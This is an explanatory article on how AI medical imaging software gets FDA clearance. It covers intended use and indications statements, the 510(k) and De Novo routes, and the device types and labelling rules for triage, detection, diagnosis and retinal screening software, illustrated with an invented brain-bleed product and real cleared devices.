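# Intended use and explainability statements in FDA-cleared AI medical imaging devices, and what regulators require of them

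## How an AI imaging product reaches the US market

AI medical imaging devices use machine learning to process or interpret X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound and other medical images. A machine learning program learns patterns from many example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of these products sharpen images or shorten scans, while others look for disease and alert a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a maker may sell a product in the United States for a specific purpose and group of patients. The maker states that purpose in writing, and some products also show the clinician an explanation of their findings.

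This section uses an invented product, BleedFlag, to illustrate the route to market. The software checks CT scans of the head, which are cross-sectional images built from X-rays, for bleeding inside the skull. When it detects a possible bleed, it alerts a radiologist, who can open that scan ahead of the others in the queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, flagged or not. The maker has a working program but does not yet have permission to sell it.

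### Device type and risk class

FDA has authority over software only if it meets the definition of "device" in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress narrowed that definition in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the change excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness, patient records, and storing and displaying certain data, as well as some software that gives clinicians recommendations whose basis they can review for themselves. That last exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so BleedFlag is a device.

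FDA sorts devices into three risk classes: class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Makers of devices in every class must meet general controls, which include registering with FDA, listing their devices, reporting adverse events and running a quality system. For class II devices, FDA can add special controls, which are binding requirements for one type of device and often cover testing and labelling. Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, which requires the maker to produce clinical evidence for the device itself.

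A product's class depends on its device type, so the maker looks for a type that FDA has already classified. BleedFlag fits a class II type called radiological computer aided triage and notification software. FDA's database entry for this type allows no output from the image analysis beyond triage and notification, which limits what BleedFlag may show a radiologist.

FDA had no device type for triage software before 2018. The statute automatically puts a new device in class III if nothing comparable is on the market, even if its risk is modest. The De Novo route lets the maker of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device ask FDA to put it in class I or II instead. If FDA agrees, it sets the controls for the new type. FDA granted a De Novo request for triage software from one maker on 13 February 2018. In January 2020, FDA (2020) published the final order that added the type to the Code of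 Federal Regulations as section 892.2080. Later makers of triage software could take a shorter route because they had an existing device to compare their products with.

### The 510(k) comparison

That shorter route is premarket notification, usually called the 510(k) after a section of the statute. The maker picks a predicate, a legally sold device for comparison, and tries to show that its own device is substantially equivalent. According to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, FDA requires the new device to have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology must either match the predicate's or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

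Real precedents exist for BleedFlag. In April 2020, FDA cleared CuraCloud's brain-bleed triage product, CuraRad-ICH, as class II software under section 892.2080 (FDA, 2020).

A device's intended use is its general purpose, judged by what its maker says and does. Its indications for use are narrower. They are the disease or condition, and the patients, for which the maker offers the device within that purpose. BleedFlag's intended use is to help radiologists put urgent scans first. Its indications might be suspected bleeding inside the skull in adults who have had a CT scan without contrast dye.

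How much evidence the maker needs depends on the indications. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, FDA scientists giving their own views, explain that FDA reviews a device for a specific indication. The performance data must support that indication and show that the device is as safe and effective for it as the predicate. If BleedFlag's maker tested the device only on adults, it has no data to support a claim about children.

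The special controls determine much of what the maker must test and report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* requires a summary of the performance testing, including the methods, the dataset's make-up, the algorithm's accuracy and the statistical uncertainty of the results. It also requires evidence that the triage works, for example that clinicians reach the prioritized images sooner. The maker must break the results down by factors that could distort them, such as the character of the lesion, the stage of disease and the imaging equipment. Suppose BleedFlag catches nearly all large bleeds but only half of the small ones. If the test set holds mostly large bleeds, the pooled figure will look excellent, and only the breakdown will show the weakness.

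This summary belongs in the labelling. In device law, labelling means the label on a device and all written, printed or graphic matter that accompanies it, including the user manual.

Labelling is one of the main means of transparency, which is the degree to which a maker clearly communicates appropriate information about a device to the people who need it. Logic is information about how the device reached an output, or the basis for a decision. Explainability is the degree to which that logic can be explained in a way a person can understand. These definitions follow principles that the US, Canadian and UK regulators published in June 2024. A manual that reports BleedFlag's accuracy on small bleeds makes the product more transparent, but it does not explain to the radiologist why the software flagged a particular scan.

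After the maker files, FDA usually decides within 90 days, but it counts only its own review days. IntuitionLabs gives a median of 142 days from submission to clearance for AI devices in 2025. During that time, FDA can put a submission on hold. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports FDA's account of one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. Over several years, FDA had put on hold every 510(k) that it later cleared under that code, in each case partly because of testing methods or results. Many of those makers had won clearance for similar software before.

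FDA gave that account in a letter of 1 April 2026, refusing a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage software, from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, FDA had received more than 45 comments on the petition, and Carey adds that most opposed it. Harrison.ai argued that a maker with a past clearance has shown it can do the work, and that radiologists would readily notice if a changed product went wrong. FDA rejected both arguments, saying that experience with one indication may not carry over to another and that a radiologist often cannot know in time that the software has erred. It gave the example of screening mammograms, where a physician cannot definitively tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. FDA's second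 objection seems weaker for brain bleeds, which a radiologist can often confirm on the scan itself. But FDA made no exception for them, so BleedFlag's maker has to file a 510(k) regardless of its past clearances.

If FDA finds BleedFlag substantially equivalent, it sends a clearance letter and the maker may start selling. The public can then read the 510(k) summary, in which the maker describes the device, its intended use and its testing.

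### How many products have come this way

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, updated on 4 September 2026, has 1,614 entries and covers decisions up to 29 June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Of these devices, 1,230 (76%) are in radiology and 1,553 (96%) came through the 510(k) pathway, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, September 2026).

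| Route | Kind of device | What the maker must show | Devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, with a predicate | Substantial equivalence to the predicate | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | That general controls, with special controls if needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 40 |
| PMA | High risk | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself, with clinical evidence | 21 |

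The radiology and 510(k) shares have barely changed as the list has grown. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, by Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, covers an earlier set of 1,016 devices, of which 76% were in radiology and 96.5% went through the 510(k) pathway.

Strictly, only the 21 devices with a PMA are "FDA-approved", though people often use the term for all of them; FDA cleared or granted the rest. The radiology figure includes software that reconstructs or enhances images, so it overstates the number of products that look for disease. FDA warns that its lists of digital health devices are not comprehensive. It finds AI devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and by device classification, so it can miss a product with a vaguely worded summary. Totals also go out of date quickly,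 and the Congressional Research Service was still giving about 1,450 in June 2026.

### What clearance establishes

Clearance establishes that BleedFlag is substantially equivalent to its predicate for the indications in its application. The holds suggest that the FDA does not grant this finding automatically, but it is a comparative finding, so if the predicate is mediocre, BleedFlag can be mediocre too. The predicate can also use different technology. Loganathan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as many as a third of the predicates for AI devices used no AI. In their own review, they found prospective validation, meaning a test on patients enrolled as they arrive, mentioned for fewer than one device in five. Most devices relied on stored data or on the comparison with the predicate.

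FDA clearance does not establish that a device improves patient outcomes. The regulation for triage software gives a shorter time to review as an example of effectiveness, but a shorter wait for the radiologist helps a patient only if treatment also comes sooner and changes the result. Very few published studies have tested whether AI devices of any kind change patients' results. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for each of the 1,357 devices that FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, from the trade news site AuntMinnie, reports that three of 1,059 radiology devices had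 a registered trial.

The search could miss a trial whose record does not name the product, and FDA holds data that the public never sees. The results therefore suggest that there is very little public evidence, but they do not show that the products fail to help. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, a co-author of the study, told AuntMinnie that buyers should treat clearance as the beginning of due diligence.

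Clearance also doesn't cover every use a hospital may find for a product. Delfino and colleagues write that premarket review cannot anticipate all possible uses, and that nobody should assume FDA has evaluated every application of a device with a general indication. They are referring to image-producing devices with indications as broad as "the entire body", which manufacturers typically support with laboratory measurements and sample images. BleedFlag's indications are much narrower, so its test data are directly relevant to its task. But those data don't show how well it works in children, or whether a hospital can treat the absence of an alert as proof that there is no bleed.

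### Which rules bind the maker

BleedFlag's maker will encounter, on the way to market, documents that can look very similar but differ greatly in legal force. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Source | Example for BleedFlag | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Yes |
| Regulation | The quality system rules for device makers | Yes |
| Special controls | The testing and labelling requirements in section 892.2080 | Yes, for this type of device |
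| Final guidance | FDA's August 2025 advice on planned changes to AI devices | No |
| Draft guidance | FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices | No, and FDA may still change it |
| Joint principles | The June 2024 transparency principles | No |

Special controls rank below general regulations here only because they apply to fewer products. FDA writes them into a regulation, and they are just as binding. A triage product that does not meet them falls outside the device type and so returns to class III.

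Binding law and nonbinding guidance often cover the same subject. Suppose BleedFlag's maker expects to retrain it on new scans after clearance. Changing a device already on the market can require a new 510(k), but since 2022 the statute has let a maker include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the changes it intends and how it will assess them. If FDA clears the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without filing again. The August 2025 guidance, which the Congressional Research Service describes as nonbinding recommendations, covers what to put in the plan. For cybersecurity, the statute requires BleedFlag's maker to submit a plan for finding and addressing security weaknesses after sale, because the software can connect to the internet. Final guidance from February 2026 advises on how to meet that requirement.

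A manufacturer may depart from FDA guidance if it satisfies the statute and regulations another way. It then has to persuade FDA's reviewers that its approach is good enough, which is a reason to follow the guidance even where the law doesn't require it.

Draft guidance gives a maker less to rely on than final guidance. The January 2025 draft covers marketing applications for AI-enabled devices and the management of those devices throughout their use, and it includes recommendations on labelling. It is still a draft nearly two years later. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA has made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Until it is final, a maker can use the draft as a sign of what reviewers are likely to ask for, though the final text may differ.

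## Writing and reading an intended use statement

The intended use statement is usually a single paragraph, and in a 510(k) file it normally appears under the heading "Indications for Use". It defines what FDA will review and what the maker may later advertise. Hospitals read it to find out which patients, scans and staff the clearance covers. Because FDA compares a new device with a predicate that has the same intended use, a few words can determine how much testing the new device needs, or whether it can use the 510(k) route at all.

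### What counts as evidence of intended use

The written statement alone doesn't determine a product's intended use. Section 801.4 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. FDA infers that intent from what the maker and its representatives say or write, how they designed the product, and the circumstances in which they sell it. Suppose a BleedFlag salesperson tells a hospital that its night staff can skip unflagged scans. That remark is evidence that the maker intends BleedFlag to rule out bleeding, even if the written statement covers only triage. Under eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, directions that omit a use the maker intends may be legally inadequate.

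FDA added the words "design or composition" to the regulation in 2021. Its explanation of the change (Federal Register, 2021) includes examples such as a stent sized for a use other than the stated one, and a device whose name, "CardioCalm", implies an effect on the heart. The software example is a function the maker has built but locked. FDA may leave that function out of its review, but the maker must get any necessary clearance before unlocking it. If BleedFlag could also measure the volume of a bleed, its maker could ship it with the measurement switched off, but would have to get any necessary clearance before switching it on, even if a customer asked for it.

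Some commenters on the 2021 rule argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. FDA replied that a company could then escape regulation by making no claims, or false ones. It pointed to a glove manufacturer that denied intending its gloves for medical procedures, although its only customer bought them only for that purpose. Many of FDA's other examples involve products with no clearance, such as synthetic drugs sold as incense, so they are only a rough guide to how a court would treat a cleared radiology product. A closer example is *United States v. Caputo*, in which an appeals court upheld a conviction for misbranding. The evidence in that case included design differences between two sterilizer versions that needed separate premarket applications.

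The 2021 rule also says that FDA will not treat a maker as intending a new use of a cleared device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that clinicians use it off-label, meaning in a way the labelling does not cover. One commenter asked FDA to delete "solely" because the word allows such knowledge to count as evidence in combination with other facts. FDA confirmed in the Federal Register that it intends this.

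Suppose BleedFlag's maker learns that a hospital runs the software on children. That knowledge alone does not create a new intended use. If the maker then sends sales staff to children's hospitals with a demonstration built on children's scans, FDA can consider both the knowledge and the sales visits as evidence of a new intended use. However, FDA said, using a drug as its example, that it would not count specific safety warnings to clinicians about an unapproved use as evidence of intent. By the same reasoning, the maker should be able to warn the hospital that it has never tested BleedFlag on children.

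### When FDA can require a limitation

When FDA reviews a 510(k), section 513(i)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (text on govinfo) requires it to determine intended use from the labelling that the maker proposes. The maker's wording therefore carries great weight when FDA compares the device with its predicate. The maker's conduct beyond the labelling matters more once the product is on sale.

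A maker could write a narrow intended use statement even when everyone expects hospitals to use the product in ways the statement doesn't cover. Congress gave FDA limited power to address this. FDA may require a statement in the labelling about a use that the maker left out if there is a reasonable likelihood that people will use the device that way and such use could cause harm.

FDA's *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices* (2002) sets out the procedure for agency staff. Say a reviewer expects emergency doctors to send patients home when BleedFlag raises no alert. The reviewer first settles every other problem with the application, then refers this one to the director of the office, who cannot delegate the decision. The director offers the maker a call or a meeting. Afterwards, the director may drop the concern, or the maker may change the design to address it. Otherwise, the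 director issues a letter finding the device "SE with limitations" (SE means substantially equivalent).

That letter specifies a limitation for the labelling, for example under "Warnings" or "Precautions". The clearance holds only if the maker includes it, and the maker must file a new 510(k) before changing or removing it. According to FDA, later devices that use the product as a predicate should carry the same limitation.

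FDA must still clear BleedFlag if the device otherwise meets the test for substantial equivalence and its labelling carries the limitation, even when the agency expects hospitals to ignore it.

### What the public summary must contain

Most outsiders encounter the intended use statement in the 510(k) summary. eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* (section 807.92) requires the maker to identify the predicate, describe the device and how it works, compare its technology with the predicate's, and state the intended use. That statement must include a general description of the diseases or conditions the device will diagnose, treat or prevent. It must also describe the patient population, but only "where appropriate".

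If the new device's indications differ from the predicate's, the maker must explain why the differences are not critical to the intended use and do not affect safety and effectiveness. This explanation is often worth reading before the statement, since it shows where the maker has extended the predicate's claim. When FDA's decision also depends on performance data, the summary must briefly discuss the tests and the conclusions drawn from them.

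Section 807.92 does not specifically require the maker to name a compatible scanner, the user, the hospital setting or the point in the workflow. Makers often include these details anyway, partly because the special controls for their device type require some of them. The statute also lets a maker skip the summary and promise instead to supply safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks, so a buyer who finds no summary for a cleared product should request that information.

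### The parts of a statement

A full statement for image-reading software has nine parts. The table gives a narrow and a broad wording of each for BleedFlag.

| Part | Narrow wording | Broad wording | What the broad wording gains and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image type and scanner | Head CT without contrast dye, from listed scanners | Head CT | More hospitals can use it, but the maker must test more scanners and scan types |
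| Condition | Bleeding inside the skull | Any urgent brain abnormality | One product covers more emergencies, but accuracy may differ greatly between them |
| Patients | Adults with suspected bleeding | Patients having a head CT | Fewer patients fall outside the label, but the maker needs data on children and on people scanned for other reasons |
| User | Radiologists | Trained clinicians | Alerts can reach the treating team sooner, but some recipients are less able to spot a false alarm |
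| Setting | Emergency departments | Any hospital or clinic | The market grows, but a larger share of alerts may be false |
| Place in the workflow | An alert before the usual reading | Help with reading | The software can do more, but may need a different device type and a reader study |
| Output | Alert or no alert | Alert, location and probability | The clinician learns more, but the extra output may not fit the triage type |
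| Effect on judgement | Changes the reading order | Supports the diagnosis | The promised benefit is larger, and so is the evidence needed for it |
| Exclusions | Named uses to avoid | A general caution | The maker turns away fewer buyers, but clinicians must guess where the limits are |

The setting affects how likely an alert is to be right. Suppose BleedFlag catches 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of scans without one. In an emergency department where 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, it raises 90 true alerts and 90 false ones, so an alert has a one in two chance of being right. In an outpatient clinic where only 10 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, the same software raises 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, so the chance is one in twelve.

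With the narrow wordings, BleedFlag's statement might read:

> BleedFlag analyses head CT scans taken without contrast dye on the scanners listed in the user manual. It is for adults scanned in an emergency department for suspected bleeding inside the skull. BleedFlag alerts a radiologist to scans with a suspected bleed so that the radiologist can open them sooner. The radiologist still reads every scan. BleedFlag does not diagnose bleeding, and the absence of an alert does not rule it out.

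This version excludes outpatient clinics, children's hospitals and alerts to stroke doctors. The narrower scope lets the maker test one well-defined use thoroughly, and a hospital can tell from the paragraph whether its planned use is covered. To widen the market later, the maker will need data for the added uses and probably a new 510(k).

### A triage statement, part by part

Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, a real product of the same type as BleedFlag, checks each scan for two emergencies, bleeding inside the skull and large vessel occlusion (a blockage in a major artery that causes a stroke). In its letter of 26 August 2025, FDA (2025) found the product substantially equivalent "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure", so the clearance covers only those indications. The quotations below are from the indications as given in Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke*, an entry in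 a consultancy's database of FDA records.

| Part | Wording | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image type | "non-contrast head CT (NCCT) images" | Head CT without contrast dye | MRI, and CT with contrast dye |
| Condition | "intracranial ICA and M1", or "intracranial hemorrhage" | Blockages in two named artery segments, and bleeding inside the skull | Blockages elsewhere in the brain's arteries |
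| Patients | "adult patients", "within 24 hours" of the start of symptoms | Adults with recent symptoms | Children, and adults whose symptoms began earlier |
| User | "hospital networks and trained clinicians" | Radiologists and other trained clinicians | Patients and untrained staff |
| Setting | "in the acute setting" | Emergency care | Routine outpatient scans |
| Place in the workflow | "workflow triage" | Bringing a scan to someone's attention sooner | Replacing the clinician's reading |
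| Output | "flagging and communicating suspected positive findings" | An alert about a suspected problem | A confirmed diagnosis, or an all-clear |
| Effect on judgement | "assist" | Help in deciding which scan to look at first | Treatment decided on the alert alone |

The last column limits what Brainomix may market under this clearance. It does not bar a clinician from off-label use, which raises separate questions.

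The condition is the easiest part to misread. The words after "large vessel occlusion" limit it to the internal carotid artery inside the skull (ICA) and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery (M1). A hospital that overlooks this limit may expect alerts for blockages further along or at the back of the brain, which the statement does not cover.

Brainomix defines the intended user broadly. The maker of Rapid SDH, a triage product for bleeding between the brain and its outer covering, instead names "trained radiologists" in the indications that Innolitics reproduces. Brainomix's wording allows alerts to go straight to a stroke team, which could save time. But the first person to see an alert may then not be an expert in reading the scan, and Brainomix's statement does not define "trained".

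An all-clear from the software would be particularly risky. Innolitics reports that in one reader study of the Brainomix product, the software's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it caught, was about 48%, against 27% for the human readers. The software therefore missed more than half of the positive cases. Some makers rule out this use in the intended use statement itself. According to Innolitics' summary, the statement for another brain-bleed triage product excludes both stand-alone clinical decisions and ruling out a bleed. Such an exclusion is worth including even where the device type already implies it, because a busy clinician is unlikely to look up the regulation.

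### A mammography statement, part by part

Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, looks for breast cancer on mammograms. It marks suspicious areas and scores them, which makes it detection-and-diagnosis software (CADe/x). The wording discussed here is from the version FDA cleared in 2018 (K181704).

ScreenPoint describes the product as a "concurrent reading aid", meaning that the physician consults the software while reading the mammogram. In a second-look arrangement, by contrast, the physician finishes an unaided reading before seeing any marks. The wording does not cover using the scores to decide which mammograms a physician can skip.

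The users are "physicians interpreting screening mammograms", a phrase that also defines the patients and the setting. Screening looks for cancer in people without symptoms, so the statement does not cover diagnostic mammograms, such as those taken because a patient has found a lump. The statement gives no age range, so readers have to infer one from screening practice, which varies between countries and professional bodies.

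The statement specifies images from "compatible FFDM systems". FFDM, or full-field digital mammography, produces ordinary two-dimensional images, so the wording excludes tomosynthesis, which builds a series of thin slices through the breast. ScreenPoint obtained later clearances to add tomosynthesis. The compatible machines are listed in a separate document, which keeps the statement short, but a hospital needs to check that list before it signs a contract.

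Transpara marks suspicious soft tissue lesions and calcifications (small calcium deposits), scores a region when the physician asks, and gives the examination an overall score. Its intended use statement therefore allows the software to influence how the physician judges a particular spot, whereas Brainomix's covers only which scan gets attention first.

Under the statement's exclusion, patient management decisions "should not be made solely on the basis of" Transpara's analysis. This clearly rules out recalling a patient, or declaring her clear, on the score alone. It is less clear whether a physician who examines the images and sees nothing worrying may still recall the patient because of a high score. The statement has no rule for such cases, so a hospital has to write its own.

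### Ages left out and "adjunct" left undefined

A maker can easily leave out an age range, because section 807.92 requires a description of the patient population only where appropriate. If BleedFlag's statement covered "patients with suspected bleeding", a children's hospital could reasonably assume that this included children, although the maker tested only adults. The omission does less harm where good evidence exists across ages. FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), a guidance document on when a specific indication fits within a general one, describes a test for the ulcer-causing bacterium *H. pylori*. FDA accepted a new indication for children as part of the test's general use because a significant body of knowledge covered different age groups and nothing suggested a different risk. A maker without such evidence should state the ages it tested.

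"Adjunct" causes a different kind of trouble. It means something used in addition to something else, so "BleedFlag is an adjunct to the radiologist's reading" sounds cautious. But it could describe at least three arrangements:

- The radiologist reads the scan alone, then checks the software's result.
- The radiologist sees the result from the start.
- The software sorts the scans, and the radiologist gives unflagged ones only a quick look.

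The first arrangement preserves an independent human reading. In the second, the result may draw the radiologist's attention away from everything the software did not flag. The third relies on the software being right when it flags nothing. A study of one arrangement provides little evidence about the other two, so a maker that wants to use the word should also state who looks first, when the result appears and who makes the decision.

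### A general claim that hides a specific use

A maker can also describe its software as a general tool while building and selling it for one clinical decision. For example, the stated purpose might be "measuring features of breast tissue" when the program's only output is a number indicating whether a physician should order a biopsy for suspected cancer.

FDA's 1998 guidance gives four levels of specificity for diagnostic devices, which help to expose the gap:

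1. The device identifies or measures something physical, such as an image or a heart rate.
2. It does so in a particular group of patients or part of the body.
3. It serves a particular clinical use, such as screening or diagnosis.
4. It affects the patient's outcome, for example by reducing deaths from breast cancer.

The breast program's wording is at level 2, but its actual use is at level 3, as is BleedFlag's triage claim. If its maker advertised that BleedFlag saves lives, that claim would be at level 4, where Lunde's search found public evidence for very few AI devices.

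Calling an indication "narrow" can be misleading, because it can cover fewer patients and still claim more for the device. FDA illustrates this with two ultrasound products that each started with a general indication for evaluating soft tissue. One manufacturer wanted to add distinguishing small structures such as tendons and nerves. FDA agreed that this was substantially equivalent, since the new wording only described anatomical detail that better ultrasound could show. The other wanted to add helping to distinguish benign from malignant breast lesions. FDA refused because a false negative could lead a physician to postpone a biopsy, a far greater risk than in general ultrasound studies, and because any change in how physicians manage suspicious lesions could affect a large number of women.

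The guidance sets no fixed rule for when a specific use becomes a new intended use. FDA weighs factors including new risks, the effect on public health, existing medical knowledge, and whether the measures of success for the general use still make sense for the specific one. If the specific use is a new intended use, the maker can't rely on a 510(k) comparison and must seek premarket approval or use the De Novo route instead.

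Disguising the specific use is a poor way to avoid that. FDA bases its review on the proposed labelling, so the breast program might pass, but under section 801.4 its design and sales material remain evidence of the maker's intent. The program's single biopsy output would be strong evidence of the specific use.

### The case for very general indications

Some intended use statements are deliberately and openly broad. Many products that reconstruct images from a scanner's raw signals, or enhance existing images by making them sharper or less noisy, carry whole-body indications that name no disease. The regulation for magnetic resonance scanners, in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, likewise describes a device for "general diagnostic use".

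Scanners have general indications partly because hospitals use the same scanner for knees, livers and brains, and no maker could run a clinical study for every question a physician might use the images to answer. Delfino and colleagues note that the law directs FDA towards the least burdensome way of getting the evidence it needs, and that general indications keep requirements consistent between products of the same type. Listing approved diseases might also make the scanner less useful without making it safer, since radiologists are trained to judge whether an image is good enough for the question at hand.

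AI-based products can inherit this breadth. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) confirms that an AI-enabled device can have a predicate without AI if the device meets the usual test for substantial equivalence. A maker of AI reconstruction software can therefore look for a predicate among conventional reconstruction products.

The weak point is the assumption that a radiologist will notice a bad image. Delfino and colleagues added a simulated lesion to a brain scan and reconstructed the image from less and less data. With the least data, the lesion disappeared from both the conventional and the AI version. The conventional image was visibly poor, so a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, but the AI image looked good enough for diagnosis.

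Jensen and colleagues studied CT scans for cancer that had spread to the liver. Three readers gave low-dose images reconstructed with AI an average quality score of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for standard-dose images reconstructed conventionally. Yet they found only 136 of 161 lesions on the AI images, compared with 159 on the conventional ones. The lower radiation dose may account for some or all of this difference, because the study changed both the dose and the reconstruction method. Even so, the study shows that images can score higher for general quality while readers miss more cancer on them.

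A general indication is therefore easier to defend for a scanner than for AI software that can lose a lesion and still produce a convincing image. A maker could test the few tasks where a missed finding would do the most harm, since requiring a study for every possible task would be excessive. Delfino and colleagues note that makers may add a specific indication by supplying data for it. Makers have some commercial reasons to do so. In the 1998 guidance, FDA observed that a competitor's specific claim can take market share, and that makers and physicians want routine uses on the label for liability and reimbursement reasons. Until a maker adds such an indication, a hospital that plans to use AI-reconstructed CT to look for liver cancer should ask for results on that task.

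## How the device type limits what the software may show

Software that looks for disease is restricted much more tightly than a general-purpose scanner. Its intended use places it in a device type, and each type has its own section in the Code of Federal Regulations. The section opens with an identification paragraph, which describes what devices of that type do and often what they do not do. The special controls follow and set out what the maker must prove and what it must print in the labeling. A maker therefore can't display a result just because its model computes it.

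Radiology has four such device types: triage (CADt), detection (CADe), diagnosis (CADx), and detection with diagnosis (CADe/x). With all four, a clinician still reads the images. The clearest rule for software that gives a result without a specialist's reading comes from eye care. The table summarizes the regulations as they appeared in the eCFR on 13 August 2026.

| Type | Place in the workflow | What it may show | Usual evidence |
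|---|---|---|---|
| CADt (892.2080) | Before the usual reading | An alert that an urgent scan is waiting | A standalone accuracy test, and evidence of effective triage |
| CADe (892.2070) | During the reading | Marks on areas that may be abnormal | Evidence that clinicians read better with it, often from a reader study |
| CADx (892.2060) | Once someone has found a lesion | Information on how suspicious for cancer the lesion looks | A standalone test, and evidence that clinicians read better with it |
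| CADe/x (892.2090) | During the reading | Whether a finding is present, where it is and what it looks like | A standalone test, and evidence that clinicians read better with it |
| Retinal screening (886.1100) | At the screening visit, without a specialist's reading | A screening result for a named disease | A clinical study of the software's own accuracy |

A standalone test compares the software's output with the correct answer, without a clinician. In a reader study, clinicians read the same kind of images with and without the software, so the study measures how the software affects their work.

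### Triage and detection

The triage regulation restricts the display most. A triage (CADt) device notifies a designated list of clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready. It may not mark, highlight or otherwise direct users to a spot on the original image. This rules out boxes, arrows and heatmaps on the scan, even if the model has already located the problem. The restriction makes sense because the evidence for a triage product doesn't show whether a mark would help or mislead the person reading the scan.

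The device also may not remove a scan from the queue, and the standard of care remains the default for every patient. Triage can still do harm by delaying scans that the software fails to flag. Suppose a radiologist needs 10 minutes per scan and is about to start on a queue of 12, the last of which shows a brain bleed. Without software, that scan waits 110 minutes. If the software flags it, the radiologist opens it immediately. If the software misses it and flags three scans that arrive later, the radiologist reads those first and the scan with the bleed waits 140 minutes. A maker that reported only the time saved on flagged scans would leave out this delay, which is a good reason for the special controls to require accuracy results as well.

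CADe devices direct the clinician's attention to part of an image, which triage devices may not do. The regulation does not allow CADe devices to triage, recommend a diagnosis or replace a qualified radiologist's review. When FDA (2020) finalized this device type, it pointed out that it had classified triage software separately and declined to change the definition.

The maker of a CADe device must show that clinicians read better with it. The regulation allows standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study "as applicable", so it doesn't always require a reader study. Without one, the maker has to argue that the software's accuracy makes clinicians more accurate, which doesn't necessarily follow, because a radiologist can dismiss a correct mark or believe a wrong one.

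### Diagnosis, with or without detection

CADx software helps a clinician judge whether a lesion that has already been found looks like cancer. This device type covers only lesions suspicious for cancer, so a maker can't use it for software that assesses bleeds or fractures.

FDA treats detection and diagnosis as different testing problems. Carey reports FDA's example of a CADx device that scores a suspicious finding the user has defined, which needs different test methods from a device that must find suspicious areas itself. A detection test measures whether the software found the lesion and how many false marks it made. A diagnostic test starts with a known lesion and measures whether the score separates cancers from harmless lumps. Software that finds nearly every lump could still score them no better than chance.

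The combined type, CADe/x, allows the widest range of outputs. It covers fractures, lesions and other disease-specific findings, and the software may report a finding's presence, location and characteristics. The regulation, which FDA published in its current form in June 2025, is correspondingly detailed about evidence:

- If the software shows a location, the maker must test how accurate the location is. A program that correctly reports a fracture but boxes the wrong bone is right about the X-ray and wrong about the place.
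- The clinicians in the performance test must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. A maker that names emergency physicians as users can't rely on a study of senior radiologists.
- The test images must represent typical patients. The maker may add extra cases only to get enough of an important group, such as people with a second disease.

### Screening without a specialist's reading

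The retinal type, listed in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, covers prescription software that evaluates images of the eye for "diagnostic screening". One product of this type, from Digital Diagnostics, screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. According to Innolitics' *K203629* (2021), it is indicated for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. Healthcare providers use it with one named camera to "automatically detect" disease that is more than mild.

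A clinic can act on the result without a radiologist or eye specialist agreeing with it first, and the special controls account for this. The maker must supply clinical data on sensitivity and specificity for each result the software reports, along with the predictive values, meaning how often a positive or negative result is right. The study must take place under the expected conditions of use and measure how much the output varies with the operator and the camera. The maker must also provide training in taking good pictures and test whether the training works. The four radiology rules have no equivalent to this last requirement, but a poor photograph matters more when no expert will look at it.

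The label must warn that the device doesn't screen for anything beyond its indications, that it gives only a screening diagnosis and the patient should be advised to get follow-up care, and that it doesn't treat the disease. The first warning matters because a negative result from this software doesn't rule out glaucoma, even though an eye doctor looking for retinopathy might notice signs of it in the same photograph.

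### What the labels must contain

The special controls also differ in what the maker must tell the user. These requirements are binding, unlike most of what FDA has published about AI.

| The label must give | CADt | CADe | CADx | CADe/x | Retinal screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the device is for | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The patients in the study |
| Intended user and training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | How users and training affect performance |
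| Reading protocol | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inputs and outputs | Input requirements only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to interpret the output | No | No | No | Yes | Through the warnings |
| Situations where it may fail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Factors that spoil the image |
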